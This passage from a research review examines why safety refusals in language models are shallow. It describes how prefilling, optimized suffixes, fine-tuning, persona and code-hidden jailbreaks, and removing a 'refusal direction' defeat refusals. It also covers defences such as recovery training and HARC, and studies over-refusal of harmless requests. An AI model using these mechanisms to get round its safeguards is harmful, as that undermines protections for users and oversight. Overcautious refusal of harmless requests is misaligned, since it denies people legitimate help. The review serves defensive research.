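with α at 0.2. Half the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests *x*′ with the model's own earlier answers *y*′, to keep its normal behaviour in place. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

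| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Many sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

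GCG is an automated search for a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes a compliant opening likely. The sampling attack generates replies under many randomness settings and keeps the worst. Neither attack edits the reply directly, so the model's improved resistance to both suggests that they too had worked by getting the model past the opening of its reply. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

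Extra safety data alone does not explain the gain from recovery examples. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same requests, using either ordinary refusals or recovery examples. Prefilling 25 tokens succeeded 75.3% of the time after training with ordinary refusals, and 3.8% with recovery examples.

Training protected the model against harmful openings roughly as long as those it had practiced on. When Qi and colleagues limited the harmful openings in training to five tokens, five-token prefills succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but 40-token prefills succeeded 41.8% of the time. When they trained with openings of up to 100 tokens, even 160-token prefills succeeded only 6.7% of the time. Training on short openings seems to have taught the model a habit tied to particular positions, while training on longer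 ones generalized somewhat better.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusal depends on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, with the largest changes at the start of the reply. They then repeated the full fine-tuning attack with a penalty for departing from the original model, strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. This left 4.6% of replies harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% when the penalty was weak at every position.

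Harmless training data did some of the same damage, mostly within the first ten steps. The share of harmful replies reached 22.1% after ten steps of training on summaries and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that chat models learn to open ordinary replies with stock phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" When new data begin directly with the answer, the opening tokens get very large updates, which may also disrupt refusals. This could explain why training on Alpaca weakened refusal, without assuming that it made the model more obedient. The explanation fits the mathematics results less well, because solutions also tend to start without a greeting, yet training on them raised harmful replies only to 3.3%.

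### Why training concentrates on the opening

One reason the habit is shallow is that supervised data contain no replies that start a harmful answer and then refuse, because human writers asked for a good reply don't write them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Qi and colleagues point out that once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize. The labels may also contribute, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal separating preferred replies from rejected ones is often in the early tokens.

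Bach and colleagues look for the cause in the arithmetic of training. The usual loss is a sum over positions, so each token contributes its own gradient, with magnitude

$$\mathrm{GradMag}(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right\|_2$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. They give two reasons why this signal should fade with *t*. A late token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient as it passes through the attention layers. An early token also influences every later prediction, so the computation behind it receives gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own. They then describe how early deviations carry forward:

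$$\mathrm{Error}(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\varepsilon_i\left\|\frac{\partial\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\partial h_i}\right\|_2$$

The term εᵢ is the divergence between the chat and base models at position *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the model's internal state there. The effects of an attack that disturbs the opening would thus build up over later positions, where the model has had too little training to correct them.

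This argument supports a mechanism but does not prove it. It applies to any training on text, so it does not explain why safety training in particular should be shallow. The error term εᵢ is also hard to interpret, because it is large wherever safety training has succeeded in moving the model away from the base model.

Their intervention is better evidence. At each step they found the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, and lowered their scores in proportion to the difference. This cut the success rate of four-token prefills on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method amplifies existing differences between the two models, so safety training must have shifted the chat model's later predictions at least slightly towards safer responses. A version that builds the correction into the weights cut the success rate of full prefilling attacks to 14.8% on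 Llama 3.1 8B and 16.4% on Qwen 3 8B, but only to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that is specific to refusals. When a model assigns probability *p* to the correct next token, the training signal on that token's score is 1 − *p*. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, so the signal is 0.99. If it gives a word late in the same refusal a probability of 0.9, the signal is only 0.1. Training therefore mostly has to teach the model how to start a refusal, since the base model can already finish one.

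Their theorem makes this precise for an idealized case. If every token after some position has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions there is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a limit on how fast the model's raw scores change with its weights. In two Llama base models, the average probability rose sharply after the opening, but only to values closer to 0.5 than to 1. At ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound doesn't show that the gradient is small. The measurements therefore support the claim that the signal is weaker late in the reply, but not the claim that it vanishes.

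In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) reaches a similar result for training that penalizes harm. The gradient at each token position equals the covariance between the reply's expected harm and the direction in which the weights would move to make the chosen token more likely. Once earlier tokens have determined whether the reply will be harmful, the expected harm no longer varies with the next token, so the gradient is zero. On either account, more data of the usual kind would not deepen refusal.

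Lyu and colleagues also showed that a model can be made to produce harmful content even after it has begun to refuse. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. Recovery training in the style of Qi and colleagues reduced the success rate to between 18% and 34%, depending on the length of the insertion, and training on the insertions themselves reduced it to between 3% and 6%. "A few tokens deep" is therefore not quite the right description. The model tends to continue the kind of reply already in progress, which the opening usually determines.

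### How much of alignment is superficial

The idea that post-training changes relatively little predates this work on safety. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Critics pointed to tasks on which performance keeps improving with more post-training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), part of the problem was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. The paper redefines the hypothesis in terms of the length of the program needed to get good performance from a model, and finds that post-training makes those programs far shorter.

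Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial share. The last step in a language model is a matrix *W* that turns its final internal state *f*(*x*) into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything in the base model except this matrix, and trained a correction Δ*W* so that the scores

$$(W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W)\,f_{\text{base}}(x)$$

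matched those of the chat model as closely as possible. Such a correction can change which words come out, but not how the model processes the prompt. They counted whatever it recovered as superficial. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Llama 2 model | Harmful replies (AdvBench) | Correct maths answers (GSM8K) | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66 | 3.7 | 34 |
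| 7B base, corrected output layer | 0 | 14.0 | 66 |
| 7B chat | 0 | 23.0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 80 | 6.6 | 23 |
| 13B base, corrected output layer | 0 | 22.6 | 55 |
| 13B chat | 0 | 32.4 | 71 |

The correction recovered all of the measured safety gain, but on average only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It reproduced the chat model's predictions almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens and less well afterwards. By this test, safety looks like the most superficial part of alignment. However, AdvBench consists of plainly worded harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues did not report whether the corrected models resisted jailbreaks as well as the chat models did. That comparison would show whether the deeper part of alignment helps models resist jailbreaks.

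### Over-refusal as evidence of cue-matching

None of this bears directly on the second sense of "shallow", since a model could judge prompts very well and still express its judgement only in its opening words. The main evidence that refusal depends on surface cues is over-refusal. For example, the safety-tuned model of Bianchi and colleagues refused to explain how to kill weeds, a harmless request that shares the word "kill" with harmful ones.

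Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this problem to the wording of safety data. A typical safety reply gives a stock refusal followed by reasons. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless questions that sound alarming, and the other two sets contain harmful requests.

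| Safety replies used in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the refusal statement nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered and reduced safety only slightly. Kim and Kim also checked which word most affected each model's predictions in a sample of 79 XSTest questions. It was a risky word such as "kill" in 48 cases for the model trained with refusal statements, and in none for the model trained only on reasons.

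The most informative row is the one with the thank-you phrase, which is not a refusal but caused almost as much over-refusal as a real refusal statement. Any fixed opening that appears only on safety replies seems to be enough to cause over-refusal. This suggests a link between the two senses of "shallow". If all safety replies start the same way, a model can do well in training by predicting that opening, often from a single alarming word. Reasons for refusing differ between requests, so the model has to use more of the prompt to produce them.

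Kim and Kim also tested whether particular words become triggers. They added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training replies whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% to 90% for the models trained on other words. The effect was smaller for "kill" and "money", where a gap of a few points is only two or three of the 50 test questions.

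The same experiments weaken the case for extending this explanation of over-refusal to jailbreaks. If jailbreaks worked by avoiding familiar cues, models trained only on reasons should have resisted them better than models trained on both refusal statements and reasons. Across four jailbreak benchmarks, the Llama model gave harmful replies 20% of the time when trained only on reasons and 21% when trained on both. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 15% and 16%. Training only on refusal statements was worse, at 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral. Reasons therefore help, but removing the statement to reduce over-refusal barely changed how well the models resisted jailbreaks. These models were trained on only 256 safety examples, so they may also rely on cues more than commercial models do.

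### Does a shallow reply mean a shallow judgement?

A model that opens its reply with "I cannot" for one request and "Sure" for another must tell the requests apart before it writes a word. The per-token divergence shows where in the reply safety training changed the model's behaviour, but not how much processing of the prompt that change involved. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a new output layer can produce refusals in the right places only if the frozen base model's internal states already differ between harmful requests and others. Their benchmarks do not show how fine that distinction is, since mathematics problems and AdvBench requests differ in many ways.

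*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) has more direct evidence. Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with a short formatting label, and the internal state at that label carries a strong signal about harm. Inserting the label again in the middle of a harmful reply brought the signal back and could stop the reply at any depth, so the model had the information but did not use it in ordinary generation. *AlphaAlign* (2025) likewise argues that models can often detect harm but learn superficial shortcuts from refusal training. *Represented but misread* (2026) intervened on models at successive stages of training and found that post-training had its effect mostly at the token positions after the input text, from the middle layers onward. If that holds for harm, safety training mainly changes how a model uses what it already represents.

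Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, build a remedy on this idea. They describe refusal as a hidden yes-or-no classification that other training goals, such as tone and style, tend to dilute. They therefore add a special token whose only job is to classify the text as safe or malicious, with its own term in the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda L_{\text{classify}}$$

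The model repeats the classification as it writes. After two malicious verdicts in a row, the system inserts the start of a refusal and lets the model explain why. This adds less than 20% to the computation required, and Li and Kim report that attack success fell from 93% to under 1% in several settings. The safeguard no longer depends on the reply's opening words, but it does depend on the classifier, and Li and Kim observed that the classifier's probabilities are often near 0.5 when a prompt's intent is hidden. Even an explicit judgement can still be sensitive to how a prompt is phrased.

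### Deeper refusals and reworded requests

Recovery training has a similar limit. When Qi and colleagues tested an attack that hides the request inside a programming task, their recovery training lowered its success rate only from 82.5% to 53.5%, a far smaller improvement than for prefilling. Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this limit in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, using a method called decoupled refusal training. They had found that, across 800 attack prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced a refusal word within the first five tokens 478 times and after them only twice.

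Their method has two parts. One trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length, much as Qi and colleagues did. The other trains it to predict the word "sorry" after every token of a harmful answer:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

Here *q* is the request, *r* the refusal and *r̂* the harmful answer. They tested each part on Llama 3 70B, with these attack success rates in percent:

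| Training | Hidden in code | Reworded by another model | Plain text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0 | 76.0 | 95.0 |
| With harmful openings | 88.0 | 78.0 | 25.0 |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 |
| With both | 21.5 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

Training on harmful openings alone helped much against attacks that had the model continue a text, but not against attacks that recast the request. Training at every position did help against recast requests. The harmful purpose is harder to disguise in a useful answer than in a prompt, so a model that keeps checking its own reply gets another chance to notice it. In the programming attack, the harmful request only becomes clear as the model fills in the code.

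Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 18.8% to 64.0%, so some of the extra safety may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0%, while average attack success rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. But Yuan and colleagues measured the lower over-refusal rate on the remaining XSTest questions, which closely resemble the added ones, so over-refusal could still be high on other kinds of harmless request.

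### Form instructions under the two views

Take a user who tells the model to open with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The chance that this produces a harmful answer is roughly a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{phrase}\mid x,f)\;\times\;P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid x,f,\text{phrase})$$

where *x* is the harmful request and *f* the form instruction. The competition view mainly explains why the first factor is high: training rewards the model for obeying. The shallow view explains the second: safety training has barely changed what the model writes after an opening like that.

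In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the answer, so the model has no instruction to obey. Llama 2 7B Chat still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens, so a model can be likely to continue a harmful opening even without any conflict over obedience. As a rough illustration, suppose a model writes a requested opening 30% of the time and then continues harmfully at the same rate as Llama 2. The attack would succeed on about 13% of requests. If the model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time, the rate after recovery training, the attack would succeed on less than 1%, although the model would be just as obedient as before.

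The two views predict the same result for many of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tried. Both predict that a compliant opening should work and a neutral greeting should not, either because only the compliant opening is hard to combine with a refusal or because only it gets the model past the point where refusals start. Both also predict that a ban on apologies should work, either because the model obeys it or because it removes the few opening words on which refusal depends. The competition view, as Wei and colleagues set it out, already includes the model's tendency to continue what it has started.

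The views differ on instructions that don't restrict how the response begins. Suppose the user asks for a cheerful closing line that presents the answer as complete. A refusal would break that instruction, so on the competition view the instruction should weaken refusal. If safety depends on the opening words, the instruction should have little effect, because the model can still start with "I cannot".

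If refusal is shallow in the cue-matching sense, unfamiliar wording should weaken it even when the wording demands nothing new. The simplest case is changing a question to a command. The inverted rules in the 2023 experiments are some evidence against a strong version of this view, because they failed despite adding much the same unusual text as the rules against refusing. This evidence is limited, though, because rules that invite an apology may also prompt one.

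## The view that models recognise harm but do not act on it

The output-layer experiment by Chen and colleagues worked only because a base model's internal states already differed between harmful requests and other text. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent the disguised request as harmful without that representation leading to a refusal. In this account, "recognise" means only that the model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, and that moving them along that difference changes how the model classifies a request.

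### Finding a direction

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set *H* of harmful requests and a set *B* of harmless ones, record the activation *h*(*x*) at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

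$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

If *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one, the projection *r̂*ᵀ*h*(*x*) measures how far a new prompt lies towards the harmful group. Subtracting the means keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful requests are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking, *r* will also separate weapons from cooking. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem for a different kind of refusal, in which a model hedges because it does not know a fact. In Qwen3 1.7B, the difference of means reflected the topic of the question as well as whether the model was about to hedge.

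A probe is a simple classifier trained on the same activations. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the information is present at that layer and token, but not that any later layer uses it. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes, which is called steering. They can add a multiple of the direction, or remove whatever component of the activation lies along it:

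$$h'=h+\alpha r\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

If refusals then appear or vanish, and random directions of the same size do much less, the direction can influence refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both interventions to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using activations at the formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate direction. They kept the one that best removed refusal when subtracted and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

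The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them answer most of these instructions, though some models still refused more than others. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

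The yoga reply has two possible explanations. The added direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have forced a refusal for which the model then produced a plausible reason. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, but wrote that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger". A weak signal along this direction during a jailbreak could therefore mean either that the model did not recognise the harm or that it recognised the harm and did not refuse.

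They also studied one jailbreak, an optimized suffix that defeats refusal in Qwen 1.8B. Across 128 harmful instructions, the suffix reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They examined the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to this direction. When the suffix was present, these heads attended to it instead of to the harmful instruction. The experiment covered only one suffix on one small model, and it shows that refusal weakened but not what happened to the model's representation of harm.

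### Separate signals at separate tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models refuse far less often when the formatting tokens after the instruction are missing. Those tokens add no information about the request, so part of the computation behind refusal seems to happen at their positions. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

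Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones can't distinguish harm from refusal, because in both cases the model behaves as it should. The informative cases are its mistakes. For each mistake, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measures which group of correctly handled requests it resembles, using a score of the form

$$s(x)=\cos\big(h(x),\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h(x),\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

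where each μ represents the centre of a group. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered resembled the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it had refused resembled the other harmless ones. At the last prompt token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by what the model went on to do. Among the neighbouring positions tested, only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

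The difference of means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering harmless requests along either direction makes the model refuse them, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions have different functions.

Zhao and colleagues distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by adding a question to each prompt, which told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to build a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but either subtracting the harmfulness direction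 or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it would have made "Certainly" more likely, so it seems instead to promote words that refuse or deny.

A LessWrong reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that a model answering "No" has answered the question rather than refused. According to the reply, the refusal direction may only make refusal-like words more likely, and it is unclear whether models have any more general concept of declining. This concession brings the account close to the shallow view, because a signal for refusal words could be strong or weak whatever the model represents about harm.

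Zhao and colleagues then applied both measurements to jailbreaks that used optimized suffixes, persuasive rewording and prompt templates. Overall, the jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasion is the clearest case they report. A classifier built on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that Qwen2 had answered, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%.

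The choice of token may also explain an apparently opposite result. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on five Llama and Vicuna models to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classed several attacks that hide a request inside a story or a coding task as safe at every layer. The paper concluded that jailbreaks cause the model to mistake harmful prompts for safe ones. But its probes used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model encodes refusal. When the paper translated two of its three kinds of probe direction into words, the safe end gave "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry". Those probes may have detected that the model was about to comply.

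*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) noted the same ambiguity and repeated its analysis with activations averaged over the whole instruction. Averaging avoids relying on the formatting token, but it mixes the signal with everything else in the prompt.

### What three attacks do to the two signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked the harmfulness and refusal directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and into the reply. In Llama, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverge through the late layers, from about 20 to 28. Qwen has a similar pattern. Using a score that favours layers where the two concepts are separate, the researchers selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

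Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found in *Knowing without Acting* that the harm and refusal directions were nearly unrelated in deep layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In early layers, they measured strongly opposed directions, with a cosine near −0.9. This early result may depend on their method, because they extracted the harm direction with the attention heads most important for refusal switched off and used a different subtraction for the refusal direction. The separation in deep layers appears with both methods and is better supported.

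Chua and colleagues measured three jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama, before the model had written anything:

| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the persona attack fits the simple view that models recognise harm but do not refuse. In the coding attack, the model seems not to recognise the request as harmful at all. PAIR is harder to explain, because the refusal signal was active on prompts that succeeded. Chua and colleagues summarise their results as showing that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their measurement for PAIR does not fit this. If that measurement is right, a strong signal along the refusal direction is not enough to make the model refuse.

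To measure harmfulness and refusal during the reply, they averaged activations over its first 32 tokens. The new harmfulness direction was the difference in these activations between harmful and harmless replies, and the new refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful replies. Under the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were strong while the model wrote its harmful answer. Under the coding attack, they were weaker but still distinguishable from the signals for harmless replies.

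Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harm in what it is writing, but that the signal comes too late to change the reply. The harmfulness signal plausibly persists, since a disguise in the prompt need not carry over to the reply. However, the direction used to measure it is computed from harmful and harmless replies, so it may partly track their subject matter, and the activations in the reply have the harmful text itself as input. The refusal signal is harder to interpret because it is strong in replies that do not refuse. The researchers also plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

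### Connecting the signals

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between harmfulness and refusal, closing the gap should make models more robust. Chua and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning method, also called HARC. Let *p*_harm and *p*_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, each measured at its own token. On harmful training prompts, the method penalizes the model whenever either falls below a margin *m*:

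$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

On harmless prompts, it penalizes any rise above zero in either cosine. It applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The table gives the mean attack success rate over four jailbreaks, the rate for CodeAttack alone, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests, all in percent. The supervised fine-tuning rows show models trained on the same prompts without the coupling penalties.

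| Model and training | Mean attack success | CodeAttack | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
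| HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HARC with DPO | 26.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

HARC cut average attack success by nearly four fifths in both models. Over-refusal fell in three of the four comparisons with the original models and rose by less than a point in the fourth, Llama on CoCoNot. Adding DPO made Llama much more robust but raised its refusal rate on CoCoNot to 19.5%. It made Qwen more robust to CodeAttack but less robust to the other three attacks.

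The results across attacks support the proposed mechanism. HARC strengthens signals already present, so we would expect the smallest improvement against CodeAttack, which left little of either signal in the prompt, and that improvement was indeed the smallest, at 6 to 8 points. But the comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because HARC also anchors the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, which could account for some of its advantage in over-refusal. Versions of HARC that penalized only the prompt or only the reply reduced attack success about as well as the full method, so catching harm during the reply was not essential to the average gain.

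The penalty raises both signals on harmful training prompts, in the hope that they stay linked on new ones, but it does not make one trigger the other. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo its effect, and Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat it.

### What recognition rules out

One version of Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization is that a disguise hides the harm from whatever part of the model detects it. If the harmfulness signal is as strong in the disguised request as in the plain one, a failure to detect harm cannot be the only reason the model complies. This applies to the persona attack in Llama and to most successful persuasion prompts in Qwen2, but not to the coding attack, where that failure remains a good explanation of how the reply starts.

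Prefilling is a cleaner case because the model computes its activations for the prompt before it reaches the prefilled words, so the attack cannot weaken the harm signal in those activations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) measured that signal. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, prefilling a short phrase of agreement cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. A harmfulness probe gave the harmful prompts that the model now answered a score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. Results were similar in three other small models.

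Other evidence for this view does not depend on reading activations. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that models retrained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests still rated those requests as policy violations that an assistant should refuse.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the activations from one request into a closely matched one and measured how much of the difference in behaviour carried over. In OLMo 3 7B, copying a larger share of the activity that represents moral content changed the model's moral judgements more and more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the level produced by a single harm direction. Refusal in that model therefore draws on much less than the model represents about right and wrong. This result may not generalize, because the test used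 42 pairs of requests and Llama 3.1 8B appeared to draw on broader moral content.

### Two ways to break the link

Finding a harm signal without a refusal shows where the failure occurs more than why it occurs. Either of the other explanations could produce it. A hypothetical model illustrates the problem. Suppose its refusal signal is

$$z=a\,H+b\,S-c\,I$$

where *H* is the harmfulness signal, *S* the strength of familiar alarming cues and *I* the pull of any added instruction, and suppose the model refuses when *z* is above 1. A plain harmful request has *H* = 1, *S* = 1 and *I* = 0. A jailbreak keeps *H* at 1, but removes the cues and adds an instruction, so *S* = 0 and *I* = 1.

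In one model, instructions override refusal, with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.5. In another, refusal depends mostly on surface cues, with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 0. The refusal signal falls from 2 to 0.5 in both. A researcher who measured only harmfulness and refusal would get identical readings from the two models and would correctly conclude that each recognised the harm and did not refuse. The researcher could not tell from these readings which model needs better training on conflicts and which needs training on more varied wording.

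The evidence from real models is also divided. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) supports the role of surface cues. It reports that inserting harm-worded text at the end of a prompt raised refusal in eight models, and that subtracting each model's refusal-related direction removed between 41% and 92% of the rise. In Qwen3.5 4B, adding the direction to neutrally worded text raised refusal by 8.6 percentage points. Alarming words can therefore drive refusal through the same kind of internal signal as a harmful request. These results do not show that models stop refusing harmful requests when the alarming words are absent.

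Other results suggest that the harm signal still affects whether the model refuses, and that the prefill has to outweigh it. When Kwon used a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29. When one refused prompt was compared with one answered prompt, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance.

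The prefill seems to outweigh the model's recognition of harm mostly through ordinary text prediction, which both the competition view and the shallow view already include. Obedience does not explain the effect, since a prefill gives no instruction. In a base model with no safety training, Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, but it stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention elsewhere.

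### Limits of probes and steering

Most of this evidence depends on probes and directions built from a few standard sets of prompts. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from the same source as the prompts used to build it, but only 0.49 to differently worded harmful requests. Harmless questions that sound dangerous scored 0.21, so the probe was not simply detecting alarming words. But when a probe built on plain requests gives a jailbreak a low score, it could mean that the model missed the harm or that the probe does not work on that phrasing. The low harmfulness readings for CodeAttack could also have either explanation.

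Steering experiments can also produce false positives. When Kwon replaced the activation at the start of a prefilled reply with the average activation from harmful prompts, refusal returned in every case. The average from harmless prompts had the same effect, so refusal returned because the replacement disrupted the prefill. In a fairer test, adding only the harm direction restored refusal on 42% of held-out prompts, against 13% for random directions of the same size. The effect is real but partial, which suggests that a direction that detects harm well may control refusal poorly.

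Changing the signal also does not always change the answer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) removed a refusal direction from several models that take spoken input. The share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from 75% in one model to none in another.

Refusal may also need more than one direction. When Wu and colleagues added the refusal direction to harmless instructions from one dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 96% of them, Mistral 42% and Qwen 2.5 only 18%. Kwon found that no single direction in a small Qwen model separated refused from answered prompts with a score above 0.73, whereas a probe that could use all the activations reached about 0.85. In the original experiments, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the weights of Llama 2 70B. Harmful requests then succeeded 62.9% of the time without a system prompt but only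 4.4% with the default one, which contains safety guidelines. The model may have been refusing partly by a second route, which was following those guidelines.

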